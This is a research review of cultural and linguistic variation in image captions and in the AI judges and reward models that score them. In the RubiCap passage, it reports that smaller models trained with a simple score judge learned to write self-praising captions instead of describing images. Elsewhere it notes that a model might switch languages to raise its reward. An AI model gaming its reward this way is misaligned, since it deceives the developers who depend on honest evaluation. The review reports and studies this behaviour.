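People often mention a feature only when it differs from what they expect, a habit linguists call markedness. Someone who expects nurses to be women may say "male nurse" but is less likely to say "female nurse".

Van Miltenburg checked whether race works the same way by hand-sorting the babies in all 697 Flickr30K photographs with "baby" in a caption. Some photographs did not show a baby, and a few babies fitted none of the three groups below.

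| Babies in Flickr30K | Photographs | Photographs with a racial label in at least one caption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 1% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 5% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11% |

Workers were about eleven times as likely to label a Black baby as a white one, but most photographs of Asian and Black babies have no label in the table. The true number of labelled photographs may be higher, because van Miltenburg searched for phrases such as "Asian baby" and would have missed a photograph whose captions said only "Asian girl". The comparison also depends on very few labelled photographs.

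The same pattern appeared in the other two languages. Dutch and German workers called people white only to contrast them with someone of another ethnicity in the same picture, and English-speaking workers did the same, with just five exceptions. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that white is the default because white people are the majority in all three countries. Workers could still indicate whiteness indirectly, with words such as "blonde".

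Workers often used ethnic labels for people in traditional dress, such as Scotsmen in kilts or dancers from South-East Asia. People wear these clothes partly to show that they belong to a group, so a caption that names the group describes what the picture shows rather than reflecting an assumed default.

If defaults depend on who is in the majority, they should change from country to country. Xirong Li and three colleagues, who collected Chinese captions for Flickr photographs in 2016, reported that English-speaking workers described a woman taking a photograph as "Asian", while Chinese workers described her as "middle-aged". Li's team thought Asian faces were probably too common in China to stand out. Van Miltenburg and colleagues repeat this example.

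That explains why the Chinese workers left out "Asian", but not why they mentioned her age, which the English-speaking workers could also see. Chinese writers may consider age a normal way to identify a stranger. The Shanghai audio description guidelines suggest "a middle-aged woman" for an unnamed character. But this is a guess based on one photograph and one set of guidelines, and counting age words in many Chinese and English captions would be a better test.

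When Takashi Miyazaki and Nobuyuki Shimizu began collecting Japanese captions for COCO photographs, Japanese workers often wrote "foreign" or "overseas" because the pictures seemed exotic to them. Most of the photographs came from Europe and the United States or from photographers from those places. Miyazaki and Shimizu then changed the guidelines to forbid such phrases.

"Foreign" is correct from a Japanese worker's point of view and could help a Japanese reader who wants to know whether a street is in Japan, but the same caption translated for an American reader would be misleading. The ban on such words shows what the two researchers wanted from a caption, but not whether Japanese readers would have agreed. Because of the ban, finding few of these words in the finished dataset of 131,740 captions would not show that Japanese speakers rarely use them. STAIR would be a better place to look,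 because the five rules that Yoshikawa and colleagues list do not include this ban.

Van Miltenburg proposed training models on captions from several cultures, so that they would rely less on features that stand out to people in one country. Combining Dutch, German and English captions would do little to change how models use racial labels, because the three languages share a default about whose race to mention. Adding Chinese captions might make a model use "Asian" less often, but it would still have no way to identify which readers find the word informative.

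### The same portraits in India and the United States

Language and country usually vary together in these comparisons. In *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019) kept the language the same by asking workers in India and the United States to describe people in English. They used 597 portraits in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt, stands against a white background and has a neutral expression. For each portrait, three workers in each country gave ten words or two-word phrases.

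| Share of descriptions that mention the person's | India, all ten phrases | US, all ten phrases | India, first phrase | US, first phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 68% | 74% | 53% | 56% |
| Age | 62% | 63% | 41% | 42% |
| Race, nationality or religion | 38% | 41% | 6% | 7% |
| Emotional or physical state | 26% | 36% | 1% | 1% |

The two groups were very similar. The gap of three percentage points for race is small enough to be chance, and the largest gap, for emotional and physical states, is ten points. Workers rarely mentioned race first, so many may have included it only because they needed ten phrases for a plain portrait. Ordinary captions don't require ten phrases, so the 38% and 41% probably overstate how often these workers would mention race in a caption.

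The workers may have had different defaults despite their similar averages, which don't show whose race they mentioned. Otterbacher and colleagues found that what workers thought worth mentioning often varied with the race and gender of the person in the portrait. One worker in the United States described an Asian man as "non-american". Everyone in the portraits wore the same T-shirt, so the worker can only have judged by the man's looks. The workers' vocabulary also differed. A worker in India described another man's skin as "wheatish", a common word for a complexion in Indian English.

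### Places, sports and a street organ

Some differences between captions come from what people know. One Flickr30K photograph shows a man sitting by a pond in the Tuileries Garden in Paris. Of the five Dutch workers, one named the garden, another mentioned a square in Paris, and a third mentioned the Arc de Triomphe in the background. No German or American worker named the place correctly. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had expected Europeans to know the garden better than Americans, but that doesn't explain why the German workers didn't name it. They may not have recognised it, or they may not have thought it worth mentioning.

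One American worker mistook the landmark in the photograph for the Washington Monument. This worker evidently thought a caption should name a landmark but did not know the right name. If the worker had given no name, the caption might have looked like evidence that Americans prefer general descriptions.

Workers made similar mistakes about sports. For all seven photographs of American football, at least one Dutch worker called the game rugby, and at least one German worker did so for six of them. For each of the three rugby photographs, at least one American called the game soccer or football. All three groups seem to have thought that a caption should name the sport.

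Knowledge helped two of the five American workers recognise the NFL team in a photograph of a man in a Denver Broncos hat and jersey. None of the Dutch or German workers recognised it. All five Dutch workers and two of the German ones identified a Dutch street organ in another photograph, while the English-speaking workers called it a yellow truck, a strange wooden trailer or an unusual vehicle.

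These three answers also differ from one another, whereas the Dutch workers agreed. *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023), a study of how Mandarin speakers name objects, proposes that people may converge on a conventional name for a familiar object, or that they may know more words for it and therefore vary more. The street organ fits the first hypothesis. Under the second, disagreement among a group's captions could be a sign that its members know the subject well.

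Readers may want a name that the caption writer did not know. Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue that Dutch users would not be satisfied with "unusual looking vehicle" for a street organ, even in perfect Dutch. An American reader might also prefer "street organ" once someone had explained what that was. A researcher could test this by telling German workers where the Tuileries photograph was taken and asking whether the caption should name the place. If they said yes, their original captions would reflect missing knowledge rather than a different norm.

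### Politeness under fixed rules

A caption writer can be polite to the reader or to the person in the picture, and Japanese has separate verb forms for the two. For a bus driving along a road, the plain form is *hashitte iru*, and the form that is polite to the reader is *hashitte imasu*. For a seated teacher, a writer can show respect to the teacher with *suwatte irassharu* instead of *suwatte iru*. Korean makes similar distinctions. English has no equivalent verb forms, so English captions provide no evidence about which forms Japanese or Korean readers would prefer.

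Japanese captions could provide evidence about politeness, but STAIR, the largest collection, does not. Yoshikawa and colleagues required every caption to use the plain style, known as *da/dearu*, and they inspected samples and removed captions that broke the rules. The plain verbs in STAIR therefore come from the instructions workers followed.

Models trained on the captions learn the same style. Yoshikawa and colleagues compared a model trained on STAIR with an English captioning model whose output was machine-translated. The STAIR model used the plain form *hashitte iru* in its caption for a two-storey bus. It scored 0.833 on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, while the translated captions scored 0.324. Awkward translation, such as a word-by-word rendering of "double decker bus", probably explains much of the gap. But the human captions in the test also came from STAIR,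 so a caption with polite verbs would have lost points even if it were otherwise identical. A shop that addresses its customers politely on its website might still prefer that caption.

Chen and colleagues told COCO workers not to give people proper names, which left little reason to use titles such as "Mr" or "Dr". The rule did not cover places, so a worker could name a monument but not a person standing in front of it. Yoshikawa and colleagues banned opinions, but Otterbacher and colleagues did not, and about a quarter of the descriptions they collected included a subjective judgement, such as "beautiful" or "normal". Workers may therefore leave out compliments and insults because a rule forbids them, not because their culture considers them inappropriate in a caption.

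Translation also hides politeness. Berger and Ponti could tell from English translations that Japanese captions mention clothing more often, but those translations don't preserve the Japanese verb forms that mark politeness.

Translation can also make a form of address look like a guess about family. The Japanese word *obāsan* can mean a grandmother or any elderly woman, and the Korean *halmeoni* is similar. A translation program that always chose "grandmother" would make Japanese and Korean writers seem to speculate about families more than they do, so anyone comparing them with the Dutch and German workers would need to read the original captions.

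The evidence on politeness in image descriptions is therefore thin. These datasets cannot show which forms Japanese or Korean writers would choose freely, or which ones readers would prefer. The Beijing and Shanghai guidelines for audio description differ on how formal it should be, which hints that people disagree even within one language. A simple, direct test would be to show Japanese readers two captions that differ only in their verb endings, once on a shop's website and once in a news report, and ask which they prefer.

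### How people want to be described

The customs above are those of the people who write captions, and the person in the photograph may want something else. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, and 11 were non-binary or transgender (three belonged to both groups). They could answer both as readers of descriptions and as people whom others often describe wrongly.

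The participants wanted to know more about other people's appearance than they usually revealed about their own. Twenty-one regularly described the photographs they posted, and 20 usually mentioned actions and clothing. Only three regularly mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities, and not in every post. One participant explained, "My friends all mostly know what I look like." Many of the others said they would consider including these details in a public post, or when speaking about race, gender or disability. Nineteen of the 25 considered information about appearance especially important when identity was the subject of a conversation, so someone who studied only the descriptions they wrote would wrongly conclude that they had little interest in such details.

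Participants wanted describers to use the words that the person in the picture uses for themselves, and to ask where possible. If the describer can't find out, 24 of the 25 participants preferred visible details, such as skin tone and hairstyle, to labels for race or gender. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a photograph of someone walking down a street with a cane. A describer could write "A Black, disabled, non-binary person" if they know how the person identifies, or "a person with darker skin" if they don't. For friends, the name "Leila" may be enough, though COCO's rules would have forbidden using it.

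This advice conflicts with several of the customs described above. Google told Crossmodal-3600's caption writers that "young boy" was better than "person", so they had to judge the gender of strangers. Workers in three languages described the man with prosthetic legs by what he lacked. The participants advised mentioning access technologies, such as canes, without assuming a disability, so a describer who followed their advice would probably mention the prostheses.

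The conflict with markedness is less obvious. Six participants described their own appearance, online or before speaking at events, partly because they thought people otherwise assume that everyone is white, cisgender and not disabled. A caption writer who labels only Black and Asian people reinforces that assumption. Removing every label would not correct it, because readers could still imagine everyone as white. Describing everyone's skin tone would correct it, but some participants worried that always mentioning appearance would give it too much weight.

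Participants disagreed about other things too. Some thought words such as "light" and "dark" could encourage discrimination by skin tone, and one asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never seen colour. A few non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly, because this affirms who they are. Two participants thought sighted describers should share any assumptions they make about identity, since leaving them out withholds information from blind readers.

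The harm from a wrong guess also varied. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said that being misrepresented had affected them badly, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. A rule that treats wrong guesses about gender and race as equally harmful would not match these answers, though the groups are small.

Automatic descriptions make it harder to ask the person in the picture how they want to be described. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) examines how Facebook decided whether its automatic descriptions should mention race, gender and age, and contrasts this with museums, where people write the descriptions. One participant in Bennett and colleagues' interviews, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI app on several self-portraits. The app described some as a 35-year-old woman and others as a 50-year-old man. Twenty-four of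 the participants thought people should control how such systems describe them and be able to opt out. Six participants supported companies releasing systems that describe appearance, nine wanted to wait for improvements, and ten doubted that the systems were appropriate.

These preferences come from a small group of people whom one of the researchers recruited through activist organisations, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most. Bennett and colleagues also based their definitions of race, gender and disability on American ideas, which may not carry over to other countries. The Dutch and German census bureaus, for example, do not record ethnicity as the American one does. The interviews also give little guidance on age, such as whether a woman would mind being called "middle-aged". They are good evidence that a describer's custom can go against the wishes of the person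 described, but poor evidence of what people in Japan, India or Germany would want.

Preference data would not reveal those wishes either, because the rater is rarely the person in the photograph. If most raters prefer "young boy" to "person with short hair", a reward model will learn to score the first description higher, even for a photograph of someone who is not a boy.

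## Which captions blind users and members of a culture prefer

A reward model learns from the captions people prefer, but few researchers have asked people to judge captions for their cultural content. Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt in *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*. They surveyed people with visual impairments, collected captions from members of many cultures, and had raters compare those captions with ones generated by models.

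### What people with visual impairments ask for

Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed 60 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants, after screening out anyone with normal or corrected vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated cultural information in captions an average of 4.1 for helpfulness and 3.9 for importance. They tended to prefer short captions to long ones.

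Cultural details usually take extra words, so the preference for cultural information can conflict with the preference for short captions, and the averages don't show which matters more. Respondents could call cultural information important without giving up anything else, such as colours or the text on a label. They came from many countries, but the published averages pool them and so don't show whether people in some countries wanted cultural information more than others.

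*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up survey that asked 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment open questions about what had gone wrong when they used AI models. Inaccuracy was a major complaint, partly because users struggle to check what a model tells them. Some respondents also said that models misread multicultural and social cues. Cultural detail therefore matters to some people even when nobody prompts them to mention it, but giving them a wrong name may be worse than leaving the name out.

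In *Unseen City Canvases* (2026), a paper on murals and other public art, 13 blind and low-vision participants valued learning about a work's cultural and historical significance, especially if it was relevant to the place. They wanted this information to be accurate and respectful. One AI description had called a canoe a "rocket shape".

### Captions revised by members of a culture

For the next stage, Karamolegkou and colleagues used VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people, each with five captions from crowd workers. The researchers hired 165 annotators to find images related to their own cultural background. For each image, annotators chose the best existing caption and could suggest a better one. The researchers kept only images that at least two people had picked, which left 324 images from 60 cultures, with two new captions each. More than 96% of the annotators proposed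 a cultural revision.

The general caption for one photograph reads "A stork with Asian symbols on a silver coin", while the cultural caption correctly identifies the coin as a South Korean 500-won coin and the bird as a red-crowned crane. A blind person in any country who wanted to know what coin they were holding would probably prefer the cultural caption because it gives the currency and value, so its advantage doesn't depend on a Korean norm.

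Captions of money also suggest that the original writers lacked cultural knowledge. They gave culture-specific information for American and Australian currency, but not for Japanese or Arabic currency. If they had thought captions should leave out such details, they would have left them out for dollars too.

The 96% figure is weak evidence that people disliked the original captions. Annotators had to look for images related to their culture and say whether they had a better caption, which was supposed to "reflect the culture information of the image". Paid workers given these instructions would expect to add something cultural. The percentage shows that nearly all of them could, but not how many would have objected to the original captions if nobody had mentioned culture.

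### How raters ranked human and model captions

The researchers then compared captions of 100 of these images. Six models each captioned the images from an ordinary prompt and from one that asked for cultural awareness. According to the main text, 60 participants judged whether each caption was accurate and ranked the human and model captions by preference.

The human cultural captions ranked above those of every model tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although raters judged these two models' captions accurate more than 90% of the time. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current models.

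Raters don't always prefer human captions, even to those from older models. In *Exploring Visual Culture Awareness in GPT-4V* (2024), raters from the relevant cultures preferred GPT-4V's captions to human ones about 70% of the time. But many of the human captions, from a dataset called MaRVL, only described differences between two images. They were written for another purpose, so their poor result is weak evidence of how well people can describe their own culture.

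Raters preferred the captions from the cultural prompt for four of the six models, but the automatic scores did not show the same pattern. The table gives each model's CIDEr score, which measures how closely its captions matched the human cultural captions.

| CIDEr score against human cultural captions | Ordinary prompt | Cultural prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 39.9 | 36.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 60.0 | 60.2 |
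| Idefics2 | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 75.2 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.8 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 72.8 |

The cultural prompt lowered the CIDEr scores of four of the six models by more than a fraction of a point. Raters preferred the cultural prompt for four of the six, so for at least two models they preferred it even though it lowered the score. Karamolegkou and colleagues suggest that the prompt produced longer captions, which automatic scores penalise. Some of the extra text was padding, such as "hinting at the drink's cultural origin". *CANVAS* cites similar evidence that automatic scores only weakly captured blind and low-vision people's preferences among model descriptions.

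The evidence that people prefer cultural prompting is weak. If raters had no preference between the prompts, the cultural one would still score higher for at least four of six models about a third of the time by chance.

The ranking has the same problem as the revisions, because the instructions told raters what to value. They listed five faults in a caption, including failure to reflect the cultural information in the image. This gave a rater who would normally have chosen a plain, short caption a reason to mark it down. The instructions also asked raters to imagine describing the image to a visually impaired friend, so the rankings seem to show what sighted people think such a friend would want. In the Wikipedia experiment by Kreiss and colleagues, blind and sighted raters differed over length, so one group's preferences are not a safe substitute for the other's.

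The published accounts of the method also conflict. According to the appendix, 54 raters, not 60, chose between two sets of captions instead of ranking them all, and only two raters judged each image. The raters came from a range of countries, but two people per image are far too few to show whether, say, Koreans and Germans would rank the captions of the coin differently.

Yun and Kim (2024), in *CIC*, reported results separately for four cultural groups. They built a system that asks a model questions about the clothing, architecture, food, music and religion in an image, then adds the answers to a caption. Forty-five participants each saw ten images and chose one of four captions for each. The Western group chose the new system's caption 62% of the time, the South Asian group 55%, the African group 44% and the East Asian group 43%.

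These numbers don't show that Western readers care most about cultural detail. Participants had to choose the caption that described the cultural components of the image, not the one they liked best. The groups also seem to have judged images from their own regions, so they saw different captions. Yun and Kim think the numbers differ because the models knew more about Western and South Asian culture.

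### Native and translated descriptions in German

If speakers of a language have their own norm for descriptions, they should prefer descriptions written by other speakers to translations from English. Frank, Elliott and Specia (2018) tested this in *Assessing multilingual multimodal image description*, using 100 photographs from Multi30K, a dataset that adds German texts to Flickr30K. For each photograph, they took a professional German translation of an English description and chose the description closest to it in length from five originally written in German. Forty-nine German crowd workers rated how well each text described its photograph on a scale from 1 to 7. They were not told to look for cultural content.

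The German-written descriptions averaged 6.57 and the translations 6.37. The difference was statistically significant in a simple test, but disappeared once the researchers allowed for length and for differences between raters and between items. Each extra word raised the odds of a higher rating by about 7%.

*A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions* (2023) compared native and translated captions in German and Chinese on features such as negation. In nine of ten comparisons, the translations resembled the English captions more than the native ones. But German readers in the experiment by Frank and colleagues hardly seemed to mind the difference. A reward model trained to favour native captions over translations could therefore learn a distinction that matters little to readers.

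But the experiment could easily have missed a real preference. Two thirds of all ratings were 7, which left little room for one kind of text to score higher than the other. Asking raters to choose between two texts would have been more sensitive. Also, a professional produced the translations, while crowd workers wrote the German descriptions, so better writing may have made up for less familiar content. Frank and colleagues warn that English and German are close linguistically and culturally, and that most of the photographs have a Western perspective. Japanese or Hindi readers might respond differently.

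### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have asked people in several countries to rank the same captions, each in their own language. Researchers would need such a study to find out whether norms differ. Some preference studies cover only a few countries. *When More Words Say Less* (2026), for example, recruited people only in the United States, Britain and Canada to judge image descriptions.

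The closest evidence is the evaluation of captioning models by Thapliyal and colleagues. Raters working in English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese compared captions from four models for the same 600 photographs, with three raters for each pair. The models ranked in the same order in all four languages. The best model's lead over the weakest was also similar, between 36 and 41 percentage points (the share of photographs on which it won minus the share on which it lost).

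This is good evidence that people in different countries can agree on which model is better when the models differ in quality. But each model generated separate captions in each language, so the four groups did not judge the same texts. All the models had also learned from English captions, so raters were not choosing between captions that followed different norms.

Experiments with images instead of captions show that much sharper disagreement is possible. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five American and five mainland Chinese annotators answered the same evaluative questions about 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture. Agreement within each group was high (0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese, where 1 is perfect), but the correlation between the groups was slightly negative, at −0.12. Convenience-store food, for instance, suggests low quality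 in the United States but fresh, reliable meals in China.

The annotators agreed about which culture each image came from, so failure to recognise the content can't explain the result. But Lee and colleagues deliberately included many questions likely to divide the two groups, so the correlation doesn't show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. Two people can also disagree about whether a meal looks appetising and still agree on how to describe it.

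People in the same country often disagree too. *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) had people in ten countries judge generated images of life in their own country. Three people rated each image, and their agreement was only 0.32 on whether the image matched its prompt and 0.36 on its overall score. A comparison of caption rankings would therefore need many raters in each country.

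Larger collections of judgements don't fill the gap either. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) has annotators judge whether a model's response is appropriate in their own locale. Their judgements can reveal a breach of etiquette, but not which of two acceptable captions they prefer. *VisionArena* (2024) contains votes from real conversations in more than 100 languages, but many of them have too few votes for a stable ranking of models, and requests for visual assistance are underrepresented.

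### Museum texts and model texts

Museum curators are another group whose descriptions people might use as a standard. *Polytropos* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compares museum texts with those of five models for 230 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the J. Paul Getty Museum. A language model read each text without seeing the object and reported whether it could identify that particular object. It named one for 32.6% of the museum texts and for 7.8% to 13.0% of the five models' texts, depending on which model wrote them.

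Many of those identifications were wrong or impossible to confirm. The language model named 75 objects from museum texts, but only 22 of those names matched the catalogue, or 9.6% of all the museum texts. For the five describing models, the confirmed share was 5.3% to 7.7% of texts, in a larger set of 374 objects. Because the sets differ, the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the curators' lead is much smaller when only confirmed identifications count.

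Some model-written descriptions replaced details of the object with features typical of its tradition. One described a Chinese stone panel as "executed in ink on stone" and linked it to literati painting, but according to the account supplied with the panel, the pattern comes from the stone itself. A reader who wanted cultural context might like that description if they didn't know it was wrong.

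Curators write from museum records to document and interpret an object, while the models all answered the same request for a description. Jiang and colleagues did not ask readers which texts they preferred. A visitor who can't see the panel might want the curator's details about its origin, a plain account of its shape and colours, or both.

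## Testing automatic judges of descriptions across languages and cultures

Training a captioning model takes far more scores than people can supply, so developers often prompt a general-purpose model to judge the descriptions. Its scores are used in place of scores from all readers, including readers whose preferences nobody has measured. Researchers have tested such judges in many languages and on their knowledge of many cultures, but few of these tests involve image descriptions.

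### Scoring a caption against a checklist

Judges can give a caption one overall mark or check it against a list of criteria, often called a rubric. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) uses a new rubric for each image. Five vision-language models first caption the image. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares these captions with one by the model in training, looking for things that at least three of the five mention and that the model in training left out or got wrong.

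Gemini turns each gap into a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether the caption gives the words "24 CARROT CAKE" on a cake. Criteria for critical failures, such as misidentifying the main subject, have a weight of 3. Important gaps, such as a missing secondary object, have a weight of 2, and minor points of phrasing or fine detail have a weight of 1. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, checks each new caption against the list, and the reward is

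reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Huang and colleagues also tried a judge that compared each caption with a reference text and marked it overall from 0 to 10. Smaller models trained with this judge learned to write captions that praised themselves instead of describing the picture, such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." In one setting, these captions beat the untrained model's in only 7.8% of comparisons. A larger model trained with the checklist produced captions that beat its untrained version's in 70.8%. GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons, but human experts also ranked the checklist-trained model first.

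In *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a single model to write the captions, set the criteria and give the verdicts. Its win rate was 2.9 percentage points higher than RubiCap's. The judge sees the caption and the checklist but not the image, so a quality that the checklist omits can't earn a reward. In one of their examples, a web page showed cars in four columns, but the caption said there were two. The judge passed the caption because the criterion required only that it mention a grid of cars.

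### How one weight changes the ranking

Suppose a checklist for the photograph of the Gion festival has four criteria. The table shows how two of the descriptions from the start score on it when naming the setting has a weight of 1 and when it has a weight of 3.

| Criterion | Weight | "A young woman in a blue robe smiles and holds a fan." | "Crowds fill a narrow street around a tall wooden float." |
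|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the woman | 2 | Yes | No |
| Describes her robe | 1 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the float | 1 | No | Yes |
| Names the setting | 1 or 3 | No | Yes |
| Reward if the setting has weight 1 | | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Reward if the setting has weight 3 | | 3/7 = 0.43 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

The captions and the judge's answers are the same in both cases, but the higher weight puts the street caption ahead of the woman caption. At a weight of 2, they tie. RubiCap's training step compares each caption's score with the scores of other captions the model wrote for the same image, then divides the differences by the spread of the scores. If these were the only two captions, training would reinforce the higher-scoring one equally whether it led by 0.20 or by 0.14. A small change in one weight could therefore reverse what the model learns from the photograph.

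In RubiCap, Gemini classifies a missing street as a critical or minor failure. The instructions rank the main subject above secondary objects, much as Google's instructions for Crossmodal-3600 did. The festival's name can become a criterion only if at least three of the five models include it in their output, so a caption that correctly says "Gion" might earn no credit for it. The standard for a good description therefore comes from what the five models tend to mention, Gemini's ratings of severity and the researchers' instructions, without input from readers in Kyoto or anywhere else.

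### Who writes the criteria

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* that a community's criteria can differ from a model's. They held workshops with ten blind and low-vision people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The participants discussed what a picture of an object from their own culture must show, and the researchers turned their answers into checklists. GPT-4o also wrote a checklist for each object.

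GPT-4o's checklist for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille by touch, required "a display for visual feedback", which a blind person can't use. Its checklist for the Mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. But its checklist for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, largely matched the community's. A model's criteria may be adequate for some objects and badly wrong for others, and a developer who doesn't know the culture may be unable to tell which.

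Making the community checklists also required choosing whose views to follow. Participants disagreed on 33% of the workshop images, and the researchers left out heavily disputed criteria, such as whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape. A similar checklist for captions might leave out the preferences that divide a community.

Using the community checklists, GPT-4o agreed with a researcher's verdicts on 78% to 88% of new images, depending on the object. It was usually too lenient. The researcher rejected all 50 pictures of a Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala, while GPT-4o accepted 17% of them. These tests used generated images, and it is easier to check whether a caption mentions a boat's stern than whether a picture shows the right shape.

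Judges can apply criteria well in other tasks. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a test of image translation, two judge models and a group of human annotators used the same checklists and ranked four translation models in the same order. This is good evidence that the judges could apply the checklists, but it doesn't show whether people in another country would have written the same ones.

### English verdicts in 25 languages

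*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) introduced MM-JudgeBench, the largest test of judges that covers both images and many languages. It has over 60,000 preference pairs in 25 languages. The researchers took pairs from English datasets, had Gemini 3 Pro translate the questions and answers, and tested 22 models.

About half of the pairs come from VL-RewardBench, an English test that covers general requests, mathematics and false statements about images. The table shows how often some of the judges matched its labels. Guessing would score 50%.

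| Judge model | Average of 25 languages | English | Japanese | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8% | 69.6% | 69.1% | 62.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.4% | 54.6% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.0% | 50.2% | 44.6% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 40.2% | 42.4% | 37.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.9% | 36.1% | 34.8% | 34.0% |

GPT-5 scored almost the same across languages, while some cheaper models did worse than guessing. Laskar and colleagues write that such models often do very badly in other languages despite doing well in English, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored slightly lower in English than on average, so they were weak judges in general.

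Kazakh is a clearer case of a language effect, since most models did worst in it. Some of the gap may come from translation. With a weaker translator, Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 58.1%. The researchers checked the translations by translating them back into English, because qualified evaluators for all the languages were hard to find. An awkward Kazakh sentence could pass this check if its meaning was still correct.

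The order of the answers also affected some judges more in other languages than in English. Reversing the order changed the accuracy of the InternVL-3.5 models by an average of 15.8 percentage points in English and 31.2 in the other languages. A reward from such a judge would depend partly on which caption came first.

### The problem of translated verdicts

In one pair, the question is about the main objects in a photograph of a dog tied to a bench. One answer wrongly adds that the bench bears the inscription "WATSON BOWL". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected this answer in English but chose it in French, citing the extra detail as a strength. The choice can't be justified by a French description norm, because the claim about the inscription is false in any language. It makes sense to keep the English verdict for errors like this.

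Reusing the English verdict in other languages makes less sense when both answers are accurate. If English-speaking raters preferred the description of the woman at the festival, the Japanese version of the pair would also mark it as correct. A judge that chose the description of the street because Japanese readers preferred it would be marked wrong. If Japanese readers would reverse one English verdict in ten, a judge that matched them perfectly would score 90% in Japanese, while one that applied English preferences everywhere would score 100%.

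GPT-5's scores are similar across languages, perhaps because it recognises errors equally well in each, because it applies the same preferences in each, or both. Its results by type of task suggest that recognising errors matters more. It scored about 84% on pairs that test for false statements and 88% on mathematics, but only 61% on general requests, where taste probably has more influence. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so current judges may do better on all three.

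The prompt for the judges also sets a norm. Its criteria are correctness, "completeness and level of detail", clarity without unnecessary words, and freedom from invented content, but it doesn't specify who the reader is or how to weigh detail against brevity. In a survey by Karamolegkou and colleagues, people with visual impairments tended to prefer short captions. A judge that followed their preference could lose points on pairs where the longer answer had won.

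The other half of MM-JudgeBench consists of questions about charts, and its verdicts come from GPT-5, not people. At least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5 on 93.5% of a sample of 300. Scores on this half measure how closely other models match GPT-5, so they add little evidence about what readers in 25 languages want.

Translated verdicts can also be used to train judges. Laskar and colleagues released more than 100,000 translated pairs for this purpose, and training Qwen3-VL-8B on them raised its accuracy by 14% compared with asking the untrained model for only a verdict. The gain is useful if the judge has learned to catch errors, but where the English verdicts reflect taste, it has learned to apply that taste in every language.

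### The same answer with different scores

A test in which a judge only picks the better of two answers can't show whether the judge uses the same scale in every language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight text-only judges and reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The prompted judges' average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, differed by up to about half a point between languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, while English, French and Italian were near the bottom.

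The reward models often ranked pairs correctly more than 90% of the time, but the share of answers scoring above a fixed cut-off differed by as much as 43 percentage points between languages. With one model, 23% of answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian scored above the cut-off. Languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores. Scores also tended to be higher when model uncertainty about the text was higher, but uncertainty did not fully explain the differences between languages.

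If a captioning model writes several Hindi captions of one image, giving them all an equal bonus does not change their ranking, just as adding a constant to every score has no effect in the Bradley–Terry formula. The bonus matters when a developer compares scores across languages. For example, a developer who builds a dataset by keeping every caption above a fixed score could end up with weaker captions in Hindi than in English. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to switch languages to earn a higher reward. They did not test captions, so the size of the effect on caption scores is unknown.

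### Tests built on cultural knowledge

Zhang and colleagues built CARB, a text-only test of reward models, by collecting questions about common knowledge, values, safety and language in ten cultures rather than translating existing verdicts. Strong language models wrote the correct answers with the help of relevant cultural references. Models wrote the wrong answers from references that deliberately didn't match the culture. Each of the 8,576 items has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%.

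The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%. Its scores ranged from 69.9% for Arabic to 83.4% for German, with English among the lowest at 71.5%. Questions about values were the hardest for the models overall. Human annotators checked that a sample of answers from each culture was appropriate, rather than choosing the ones they liked best. CARB therefore measures what a reward model knows about a culture more directly than whether it shares that culture's preferences.

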